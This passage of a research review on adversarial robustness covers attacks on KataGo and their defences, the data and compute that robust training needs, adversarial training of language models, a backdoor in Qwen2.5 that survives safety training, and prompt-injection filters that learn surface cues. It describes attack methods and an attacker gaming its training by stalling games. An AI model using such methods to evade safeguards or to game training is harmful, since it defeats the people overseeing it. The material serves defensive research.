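| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Narrow ring | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Big ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last in the series | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Atari | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
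| Nine rounds of training | Stalling | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original, trained further | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack as starting points for 0.08% of its self-play games. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its training data includes the outcomes of such fights. Wu added more positions as Go players found them online, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

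This defence stopped the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks. Using a slightly different version of the attack, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The December 2023 network had received about three times as much of this training, but Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of weakness in it. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return. The "superko" rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's groups that had looked dead survives.

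KataGo offered the stones, which a human player would not do, even though its training included this rule and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. A plausible explanation is that the rule hardly ever affects a normal game, so training did little to teach the network the exception.

The attacker that found this had also learned to exploit the training set-up. At one stage it dragged out 59% of its games to the move limit, where the software scored the board as it stood. The attacker stopped stalling after the researchers scored these games as worse than any ordinary loss.

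The gift attacker did much worse once KataGo had more than about 1,000 visits. KataGo has to look only a few moves ahead to see what it will lose by the gift, so a moderate search is usually enough. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, which helps explain why extra search is less useful there. The December 2023 network was also still vulnerable to cyclic attacks, and another attacker won 27% of games at 65,536 visits, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

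In February 2024, Wu added positions from both of these attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the narrow-ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker from May 2023 and trained it against the new network for 293 GPU-days, 0.7% of the computation used to train that network. The attacker learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

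The big-ring attacker was better than the narrow-ring attacker, so the rise in the best win rate at 65,536 visits from 27% to 56% does not by itself show that KataGo had become weaker. Against the December 2023 network, the big-ring attacker won 35% of games at that visit count, more than the narrow-ring attacker did, even though its final stage of training was only about a quarter as long. The researchers suspect that the narrow-ring attacker had happened on a version of the attack that was hard to improve. Win rates from a single attacker are therefore an unreliable way to compare two defended networks.

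### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer relied on people to supply positions, and these made up a very small share of the training. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough approach, iterated adversarial training, starting from the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at normal Go. In each attack phase, the researchers froze KataGo and trained the attacker until it won most of its games or used up its budget.

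During the defence phases, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits per move against the attacker it was training on, and it kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. But it rarely reached 100%, which is odd given how badly these attackers play. It also remained easy to beat when it used only a few visits per move.

After the ninth defence phase, the researchers trained one last attacker. It won 42% of games against KataGo at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512. Like every other attacker in the series, it captured a ring. The attackers changed the size and position of the ring from round to round, and especially the shape of the group inside it. The second built a very large inside group, while the last settled on a small diamond. KataGo learned to beat each version, but this did not teach it to beat the next, even though a human player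 would find them all about equally easy to handle, because capturing the inside group works every time.

The last attacker was built on eight earlier ones, which a real attacker would probably not have. The researchers therefore trained two attackers without using the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to use rings, and still learned a ring attack. They called it the atari attacker because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move.

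This attacker gets KataGo to build a ring with "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one point of the gap, the owner can link the stones by playing on the other. Finally, the attacker threatens to cut one of the joints, and KataGo links it as usual. That move fills the ring's last liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the attacker's exposed stones.

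The atari attacker won 81% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other outsider, which tends to pass on its first few moves, showed almost the same pattern. So the nine rounds seem to have made KataGo harder for an outsider to beat at high visit counts.

It is hard to know how much harder the defended program was to attack. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. The atari attacker's training had levelled off when the researchers stopped it, which could mean that it would never have improved or that it needed more training to find such a strategy. The last attacker in the series shows that KataGo still had weaknesses at 65,536 visits.

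The experiment may also understate what iterated training can do, since nine rounds with a larger budget might have achieved more. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, partly because the budget no longer allowed for long attack phases. The researchers were unsure whether training against such weak attackers taught KataGo anything useful.

### What the attacks cost

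In this experiment, the attack phases took 18 times as much computation as the defence phases, yet the last attacker used only 26% as much as the defended program. The breakdown below, in GPU-days, shows how both figures can be true.

| Stage | GPU-days | Part of the defended program's total? | Part of the last attacker's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's original training | 21,681 | Yes | No |
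| Original cyclic attacker | 2,223 | Yes | Yes |
| Nine defence phases | 282 | Yes | No |
| First eight attack phases | 4,110 | Yes | Yes |
| Ninth attack phase | 1,005 | No | Yes |
| Total, allowing for rounding | | 28,296 | 7,337 |

The ratio of 18 compares the nine attack phases with the nine defence phases and leaves out everything before them. The 26% compares the two totals. About 77% of the defended program's total is the ordinary training that made KataGo good at Go, which is the main reason the attacker's share looks small. The defended program's total also includes the attackers it trained against, since a developer who wanted the same defence would have to create them.

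Going by the averages, a developer considering another round should expect to use around 570 GPU-days to find an attack and 30 to train the program to resist it. Beating the finished program took 1,005 GPU-days for someone who already had the eight earlier attackers, or less than 4% of the defended program's total. An outsider without them could win most games at 512 visits using 1,401 GPU-days, the full compute for the atari attacker.

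Tseng and colleagues conclude that the search for attacks was the bottleneck. They suggest looking for more efficient ways to generate attacks, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations instead of its input. They also suggest methods that train a population of players.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

The cyclic attack also works on other strong Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. The vulnerable open-source programs all use convolutional networks, and the closed ones probably do too. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, one layer at a time, so distant parts of the board can affect each other only after several layers. KataGo's developer had suggested that such networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings.

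To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two patches and lets each patch draw directly on information from all the others. They trained the new program from scratch through self-play, without any hand-made cyclic positions. At 65,536 visits, it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professional players.

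The original attacker loses to amateurs and had never played a transformer, but it won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers estimate that training the transformer took 563 GPU-days, and the attacker's full training took more than four times as much. The test shows that a transformer can have the cyclic weakness, but gives no reason to think that finding it takes little compute.

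A deeper transformer might do better, since recognising a ring could take more layers than this one had, but two results make that less likely. First, the researchers built a cyclic position on an 11×11 board, where a ring covers little distance. At 512 visits the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning, although Black was winning. When they swapped a single stone, which broke the ring, the estimate dropped to 2%. Second, the transformer's attacker also beat a convolutional network they had trained by the same method, so the attack did not depend on a peculiarity of transformers.

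Architecture may still make a difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. Each network played the original cyclic attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 70% of these games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

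This is a sizeable improvement against a fixed attack, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their mixed network. The pure transformer also did well against the original attacker until that attacker trained against it. The mixed network might lose in the same way.

### What the defences achieved

The defences protected KataGo against attacks it had already faced. Each defence phase in the nine-round experiment took only 8 to 85 GPU-days, less than 0.4% of the compute used for KataGo's original training. The defended program became modestly weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits it lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo, but it was still clearly superhuman.

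New attacks on KataGo also became less reliable. At 4,096 visits, the best attacker in the table won 75% of its games against a defended KataGo network, compared with 97% for the original attacker. The narrow-ring attacker built almost the same shape in every game, whereas the original attacker varied its rings. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that the hand-made positions had left fewer weaknesses to exploit.

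Training the big-ring attacker took 3,671 GPU-days, 65% more than the 2,223 for the original attacker. KataGo's own training had almost doubled in the meantime, so the attacker's compute hardly changed as a share of the defender's, going from 10% to 9%. The big-ring attacker's total includes the compute used to train two predecessors, however, and nobody knows whether a new attacker trained from scratch could have achieved the same result with less.

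At low visit counts, the defence may not have increased the training needed to beat the program. After 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker was winning over 60% of games against the nine-round program at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

By the human standard, all of the defended programs failed. An amateur who took over at the right moment could make the correct move almost every time. People could also carry out several of the attacks themselves. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt by imitating the big ring. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, and found that attack the easiest of all these to carry out. The narrow ring took Pelrine more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits, and the gift attack worked at one visit but not at 256 or more.

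The defended programs improved quickly against the gift and atari attackers when they searched more at inference time. But to overcome the strongest cyclic attackers, they needed more extra search than they would have needed to overcome a copy of themselves.

### Why cyclic attacks kept working

Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play another likely one. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits is unlikely to explore unusual positions. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither learns to defend one, and both can end up judging groups in a way that works in normal games but fails badly on rings.

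This explains well why the undefended programs were vulnerable. It is less convincing for the defended ones, which had played a great many games with rings in them. The experiment by Ju and colleagues also counts against self-play as the whole explanation. Their convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and still lost 70% of its games to the cyclic attacker. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the common cause may be a shortage of examples, whatever kind of games the program learns from. (Their network was fairly small, and every game began with a ring already on the board, so this is suggestive at best.)

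KataGo learned little about other rings from the examples it did get, and a shortage of examples doesn't explain this. Tseng and colleagues think the networks fail to represent the cyclic shape as a general feature, though amateur players learn it easily. Two separately defended programs had some of the same gaps, which provides some support for their explanation. The last attacker in the nine-round series had never trained against the December 2023 network, which had learned from different examples of the same attack, yet it won 36% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

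To find the source of the problem, Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activations on a position with a ring and on an almost identical position without one. The activations were similar in the early layers but differed sharply in a few channels of layer 26. Training on cyclic positions had changed the activations in those same channels, so it seems to have altered how the network processes rings. No one has shown what these channels compute or why the change did not carry over to rings of other shapes.

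The most likely explanation on present evidence is that KataGo saw too few rings in training to learn about them, and then learned about them one variety at a time. The gift attack needs a separate explanation because it involves no ring.

### KataGo's networks since 2024

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. Tseng and colleagues attacked the last network with KataGo's older, smaller design because their software needed extra work to run the larger design KataGo had just adopted. The KataGo project's training site lists two more strong networks from outside contributors, released in March and April 2026. The April network was the strongest on the site as of July.

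In August 2026 the project released a transformer network, and the Go analysis service AI Sensei switched to it immediately. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the new analysis is significantly stronger at about the same speed. This supersedes one finding of Tseng and colleagues, whose transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse for the same amount of computation.

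No one appears to have published a test that trained a new attacker against any of these networks. Their ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, so they are weak evidence of how well the networks resist cyclic attacks. The contributor behind the March 2026 network trained it mostly on KataGo's public data, which presumably includes the games that start from cyclic positions, so the old attackers probably no longer beat it. A new attacker probably would, as new attackers beat each of the defended networks up to May 2024. But no one has yet attacked a program that combines a strong transformer with several years of training on cyclic positions.

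## How much data and computing does a robust defence need?

Training a robust model can take far more examples than training an accurate one, even when the developers know exactly what an attacker may change. Image classifiers have needed hundreds of millions of generated images to reach moderate robustness. On simple tasks, language models have learned to resist one kind of attack from about a thousand attacked examples, but finding each example takes a lot of computation. For a model of a given size, attackers gain more than defenders when both double their computation.

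### Why one example can be enough, or far too few

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that on one simple task, no learning method can avoid this extra need for data. Each input in the task is a list of d numbers, where d is called the dimension, and belongs to one of two classes. The inputs follow a simple rule:

x = y·θ + noise

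- y is the class, either +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- θ is the centre of class +1, and −θ is the centre of class −1. Its length is √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The learner does not know θ.
- The noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and is independent for each of the d numbers. Its standard deviation, σ, may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).
- The attacker may change every number by up to ε, much like the pixel limit for images.

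When d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every entry of θ is +1 or −1, each number in an input is only weak evidence of the class, because the noise is five times as large as the signal. Together, the 10,000 numbers are strong evidence. The learner can take one labelled example, flip its sign if the class is −1, and use the resulting numbers as weights. To classify a new input, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in the new input, so most of it cancels out. The error rate is well below 0.1%.

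The attacker may now change each number by up to 0.5, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. The attacker uses the weights to move every number in the direction that pushes the total towards the wrong answer, so the noise in the weights no longer cancels out. Together the changes shift the total by about 20,000, twice the typical input's margin of 10,000, so the classifier gets almost every attacked input wrong.

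More examples help because averaging them shrinks the noise in the weights and leaves θ intact. With ten examples, the error rate under attack falls to about 0.4%. The number needed grows with the dimension, however. The noise in the weights shrinks to the size of the signal when the number of examples reaches about σ², and σ² can be as large as a constant times √d. If d rises to a million and σ rises in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the learner needs about 60 to keep its error under attack below 1%. At larger d, each hundredfold increase in dimension multiplies the number needed by close to ten.

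The theorem covers the general case. When σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example gives an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability. For ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough to reduce the error under attack to 1%. For smaller ε, one example is enough. The figures above for ε = 0.5, which is above this range, come from a direct calculation. When σ is of order d^(1/4), any learner with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong, which is no better than guessing.

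These bounds are loose at realistic sizes. For d = 10,000 and ε = ¼, the constants in the proofs give an upper bound of 400 on the number of examples needed and a lower bound of less than one. So √d, which is 100 here, describes how the requirement grows, not how many examples are needed.

The lower bound applies to every learning method because it depends only on the information in the examples. After a few examples, the best estimate of θ is a shrunken version of their average. If every entry of that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract it from inputs in class +1 and add it to inputs in class −1. Given the examples, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no rule can tell them apart. The log d appears because the attacker has to cancel even the largest of the d entries.

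### What the theorem leaves out

The extra data requirement depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a task in which every number is either +1 or −1. An attacker who can change each number by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so rounding every number back to +1 or −1 before classifying removes the attack completely, and one example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of digits it needed for robust training. The same step made no significant difference on colour photographs.

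The lower bound also assumes that θ could point in any direction. A learner with good prior knowledge of the data could need fewer examples, and real images may be less noisy than the theorem requires. The bound is therefore a reason to expect robust training to need more data, but it can't be used to calculate how much a particular classifier needs.

The theorem covers only a known set of allowed changes, so it gives no guarantee against a new attacker who rotates the picture or makes a larger change to a few pixels. It also does not carry over easily to Go, which has no equivalent of the pixel limit.

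### Overfitting and extra images

Real image classifiers face a similar shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as horses and trucks. The network correctly classified nearly all of the attacked training pictures, but only 47% of the attacked test pictures. It classified 87% of the unattacked test pictures correctly, so most of the failure to generalise came from the attacks.

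Longer training makes this worse. An ordinary network usually keeps improving on new pictures even after it has fitted all of its training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during adversarial training the error on attacked training pictures keeps falling, while the error on attacked test pictures reaches a minimum and then rises. They called this "robust overfitting". On CIFAR-10, the test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), but ended at 51.4%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

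Developers can avoid most of this damage by stopping training early. With early stopping, the basic method of Mądry and colleagues did as well as TRADES, a later method that had seemed a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all recent improvements to adversarial training. Of the other remedies for overfitting they tried, only adding unlabelled pictures did better, though its results varied widely during training.

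The theorem suggests why unlabelled data could help. In the two-class example, one labelled input is enough to build a classifier that is almost perfect on ordinary inputs. The learner could use that classifier to label many more inputs and then average them, so the extra data for robustness would not need human labels. In 2019 several groups, including Carmon and colleagues, showed that unlabelled data can help adversarial training.

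Researchers then turned to pictures made by generative models. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 300 million of them. It classified 74% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks, up from the previous record of 71%.

They also trained many smaller classifiers to predict how much further this approach could go. Their formula has the form

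loss ≈ a/N^α + b/n^β + floor

where N is the number of parameters in the model and n is the number of training pictures. Increasing N and n shrinks the first two terms, but the floor remains. Better generated pictures lower the floor, yet even with unlimited pictures of perfect quality, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%.

People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures in a small study. Part of the remaining error is a fault in the test, because some of the changes, although within the pixel limit, altered the picture enough that its original label no longer fitted. Getting from 74% to the human level by scale alone would still take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, about a billion times the computation used for the record model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this would take around 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, and concluded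 that progress requires better algorithms and architectures.

### Image robustness in 2026

The records have barely improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 models on RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. The table shows the leading models on three image datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
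|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

All three leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training, and no model on the ranking is newer. Researchers may have stopped submitting models, so the ranking could miss later progress. Still, the CIFAR-10 leader fails on about a quarter of attacked pictures.

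The robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Where Bunzel could compare a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the robust model was on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the pictures and the kind of attack. More training data can narrow this gap but has not closed it.

### A thousand attacked examples for a language model

Howe and colleagues studied the same questions in two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They turned most of the models into classifiers, which makes it easy to tell whether an attack has succeeded. The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and checking whether two passwords matched.

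The main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text. It starts with arbitrary tokens and improves them step by step, using the model's gradients to find promising replacements.

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

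The researchers then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new attacked examples and added these to a pool. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, mixing ordinary text with attacked examples from the pool and favouring attacks that were recent or still caused large errors. They also strengthened the attacks each round, because a fixed attack would soon have stopped working.

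On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, by which time the pool held 1,000 attacked examples. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed steady or improved.

Comparing this with 300 million pictures makes the language models look more efficient than they were. The Pythia models had already trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, most of the tasks were easy, and every attack in the training data had the same form. A classifier could have resisted many of these attacks by learning to ignore a few strange tokens at the end of the text. The training protected against a stronger version of the same attack, but it failed when the tokens came at the start.

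A defence can depend heavily on having the right examples. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. A developer who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor by training against it with 128 to 256 examples. Without that knowledge, safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

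### Why larger models need fewer examples but more computation

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much computation per example. It would save computation overall only if it needed fewer than a tenth as many examples, and the larger models in these experiments did not reduce the number of examples by that much.

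Canale measured the trade-off by reanalysing the data of Howe and colleagues, with a plan registered before looking at the results. For each of eight Pythia models, up to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale calculated how much training it took to bring the attack success rate on the spam task down to 10% or less. With N for the number of parameters, the results were roughly

examples needed ∝ N^(−0.42)

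computation needed ∝ N^0.60

A tenfold larger model needed about 38% as many examples and four times as much computation. The 95% interval for the computation exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. Estimates from three other tasks ranged from 0.35 to 0.49.

Making a larger model robust took more computation in absolute terms, but a smaller share of the computation used for its original training. The original training computation for Pythia models grows in proportion to model size, while the computation for the defence grew more slowly. The defence used about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model in the analysis and 0.03% for the largest.

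Finding attacks probably takes most of the computing needed for the defence. The attack tries 128 candidate changes at every step and runs for up to 64 steps in the last training rounds. Finding one attacked example can therefore take more than 8,000 runs of the model, whereas training on it takes as much computing as three runs. Reusing calculations for the unchanged part of the text can make the search faster, but the search is still likely to use most of the computing, as it did in the Go experiments. For images, where gradients give more useful directions, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a typical attack increases the computing for each training step only about ninefold.

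It is less clear why the larger language models needed fewer examples. It may be partly because they were more robust to begin with. Howe and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved at similar rates regardless of where they started, and that larger models that started out more robust kept their lead without extending it.

The training schedule may also have exaggerated the difference. To spend similar amounts of computation on each model, the researchers trained the largest for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, increasing the attack from 8 to 64 steps over each model's training. By the third round, the largest model was training on attacks of about 42 steps, and the smallest on attacks of about 11. Canale notes that this plausibly inflated the computation smaller models needed, which would make scaling look better than it is. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but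 their exponent for computation could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide a range to show whether the schedule exaggerated the difference.

### When attacker and defender both double their budgets

An attacker can also spend more. Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, both before and after adversarial training. They combined the two sides in a plot with the defender's training computation, D, along the bottom. The vertical axis shows A, the computation that the attacker needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, and each model size has its own curve. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to

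A = k·D^s

where s is the slope and k sets the height of the line. If s were exactly 1, doubling the defender's computation would double the attacker's cost. In the experiments, the slope was below 1 for every model size.

Suppose that s is 0.5 and k is 1, and that the defender uses 100 units. The attacker then needs √100 = 10 units. If both sides double the units they use, the attacker has 20 but needs only √200, or about 14.1, so the success rate rises above 2%. To double the number of units the attacker needs, the defender would have to use four times as many.

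The slope shows which side gains as budgets grow, but not which side is ahead today. A defender does adversarial training once, while an attacker has to spend computing power on each input. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker needs about 50 inputs on average for one success. That may be practical for someone who wants a single harmful answer but not for someone who needs thousands.

As models grow, the attacker needs more computation to overcome a given amount of defence, so the curves for larger models lie further up and to the left on the plot. In the example, if a larger model doubled k to 2, the attacker would need 28.3 units at D = 200 instead of 14.1, which is more than the 20 units available. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this shift continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually require more computation than defending it.

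### How far to trust the extrapolation

Some of the shift has little to do with better defences, because every step of the attack requires running the model, and larger models take more compute to run. The larger Pythia models also took more steps to attack, but before adversarial training the Qwen2.5 models took similar numbers of steps at every size. The extra compute per step still deters attackers, but the developer also needs more compute for every ordinary query.

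The projection also goes far beyond the data. The largest model in the reanalysis by Canale has 2.6 billion parameters, about 340 times as many as the smallest. A model with a trillion parameters would be almost 400 times larger again, and the 95% interval implies that its defence would need between 12 and about 100 times as much computation. The computation needed may also rise faster among the larger models, though the evidence for this was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). These figures cover only the defender's side, so we cannot tell from them when attacks would require more computation than defence.

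In image models, robustness to small changes in the input also improved smoothly with scale, but the best-fitting curve levels off well before perfect accuracy, and reaching that plateau would take an impractical amount of computation. Language models may have a similar limit that the experiments on them were too small to reveal.

A greater problem is that the plot assumes the attacker keeps using the same method. Howe and colleagues found that the slope was even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. A more efficient search, or a person who spots a weakness the search missed, could also immediately reduce the computing an attacker needs. Defenders could improve their methods too. For example, disturbing the model's internal activations generates training attacks with less computing, and might make the slope steeper.

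The trend towards larger models is therefore decent evidence that resisting a known attack will take less computing relative to building the model, but much weaker evidence that defenders will overtake attackers who can change their approach.

### Computation at the time of use

A defender can also use more computation when answering a query, as KataGo does when it searches more before each move. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested this on models that take both images and text. Extra computation made them more resistant to strong attacks, but the paper argues that this works only if training has prepared the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. Better performance on ordinary inputs did not by itself improve performance under attack.

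The same paper cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning can even increase the risk when outsiders can see the model's reasoning or the model acts on its own. Computation at the time of use therefore seems more likely to add to robust training than to replace it.

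## Why does resistance to known attacks often fail against new ones?

A defender may fail against a new attack because its training attacks covered too narrow a range, or because it learned surface cues, such as a commanding tone, instead of the feature that makes an input an attack. Tests on language models suggest that surface cues are a large part of the problem. Rewording an attack can defeat a defender, and harmless text that resembles an attack can set off false alarms. The two explanations overlap because a defender is most likely to keep relying on a cue when few training examples contradict it.

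### Too few attacks or the wrong lesson

Suppose every prompt injection in a training set is meant to divert the model from its task and is written in a commanding tone, while no harmless document has either feature. A filter could learn to block text meant to divert the model, or to block text in a commanding tone. Both rules classify every training example correctly, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer the first, which is the correct one. The rules give different results only on text with one feature but not the other, and the training set contains no such text.

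| | Tries to divert the model | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Commanding tone** | In the training set; both rules block it | Not in the training set; the tone rule raises a false alarm |
| **Ordinary tone** | Not in the training set; the tone rule misses the attack | In the training set; both rules allow it |

Researchers can test for these mistakes directly by rewording an attack while keeping its goal the same, or by finding harmless text that looks like an attack. A filter that has learned the right feature but has seen too few attack methods should do fairly well on both tests and fail mainly when the method is new.

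Adding training examples can also help show why a filter fails. If the training set merely lacked one kind of input, a modest number of examples of that kind should fix most of the failures, even on inputs that look quite different from the new examples. If the filter relies on cues, the new examples may fix only failures on inputs that closely resemble them.

These explanations overlap. The tone rule results from poor coverage, since the developers could have included harmless text in a commanding tone in the training data. But real text has many possible cues, and breaking the link between attacks and tone may leave the links with length, formatting and position intact. KataGo's trouble with cyclic attacks looks similar, since it learned to defend rings one variety at a time.

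### Learning with a known set of changes

A perturbation set contains, for each input, every altered version that the attacker may use. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked when a developer who knows this set can learn a robust classifier from ordinary labelled examples.

Their answer depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that accept every number below some cut-off and reject the rest have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but they can never accept the larger of two numbers and reject the smaller.

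If the VC dimension is finite, robust learning is possible for every known perturbation set. When some classifier in the class resists all the allowed changes, the number of examples needed is at most about

VC × VC* / ε

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here ε is the error under attack that the developer will accept, and VC* is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers, VC* is roughly proportional to VC. For some other classes it grows exponentially, so that a VC dimension of 10 allows a VC* of up to 2,047. The result therefore shows that robust learning is possible, but it may take far too many examples.

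For some classes, the learner also has to return a classifier from outside the class. In the basic construction behind this result, each classifier has isolated blind spots next to some ordinary inputs, and no two classifiers share a blind spot. A learner that must pick one classifier can check it on the training examples, but it may still have blind spots next to inputs the learner hasn't seen. A majority vote of any three classifiers has no blind spots, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

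The full construction defeats every learner that picks a single classifier from the class, including ordinary adversarial training, no matter how many examples the learner has. But the construction is artificial, so it may have little to do with why neural networks fail.

### Learning when the changes are unknown

Developers often don't know the perturbation set. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) studies learners that can learn about this set only by querying an attacker. It starts with a perfect attacker, which either finds an allowed change that fools the current classifier or correctly reports that none exists.

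One of their algorithms resembles adversarial training. It requests an attack on each training example and updates the classifier whenever an attack succeeds. It stops after a full pass through the examples in which no attack succeeds.

Montasser and colleagues proved that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attacker exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. This dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent, choosing examples one at a time, can force on the best possible learner. Requiring it to be finite is stricter than requiring a finite VC dimension.

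Suppose a classifier accepts inputs below a cut-off and rejects those above it. All ordinary inputs are either at 0, which it should accept, or at 1, which it should reject. The attacker can push both kinds towards the middle, as far as some meeting point, so a robust classifier has to put its cut-off there. A developer who knows the perturbation set can do this immediately, but ordinary examples alone reveal nothing about where the meeting point is.

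Each successful attack rules out the cut-offs on one side. With a million possible meeting points, a learner that halves the remaining range each time needs about 20 attacks. The theorem implies that no learner can always succeed with fewer than about 10 queries, even with unlimited ordinary data. If the meeting point could be any number between 0 and 1, no fixed number of queries would be enough. Extra ordinary data can therefore help in the ways described in the previous section without replacing examples of attacks.

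The guarantee is narrower for real attackers, which are imperfect. The learner can limit its errors against future attacks from the attacker it trained with, if that attacker does not learn or adapt. A newly trained attacker does not meet this condition. Montasser and colleagues warn that an attacker that adapts to the finished classifier, or a different attacker, might cause a much higher error rate.

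A defender that keeps learning after release also has a guarantee. Suppose it sees each successful attack, learns the right answer, and updates optimally. If some classifier in its class resists every allowed attack, the number of successful attacks cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension of the class, whoever the attacker is.

The limit on successful attacks can be enormous. A class with K members has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ K. For a network with ten million parameters of 16 bits each, that gives a ceiling of 160 million successful attacks. The true figure may be much lower, but the theory offers little reassurance to a developer who can tolerate only a few.

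### What a certificate covers

Some methods can prove that no attack within a limit will work. In randomised smoothing, the developer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of at least p. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change to the picture smaller than

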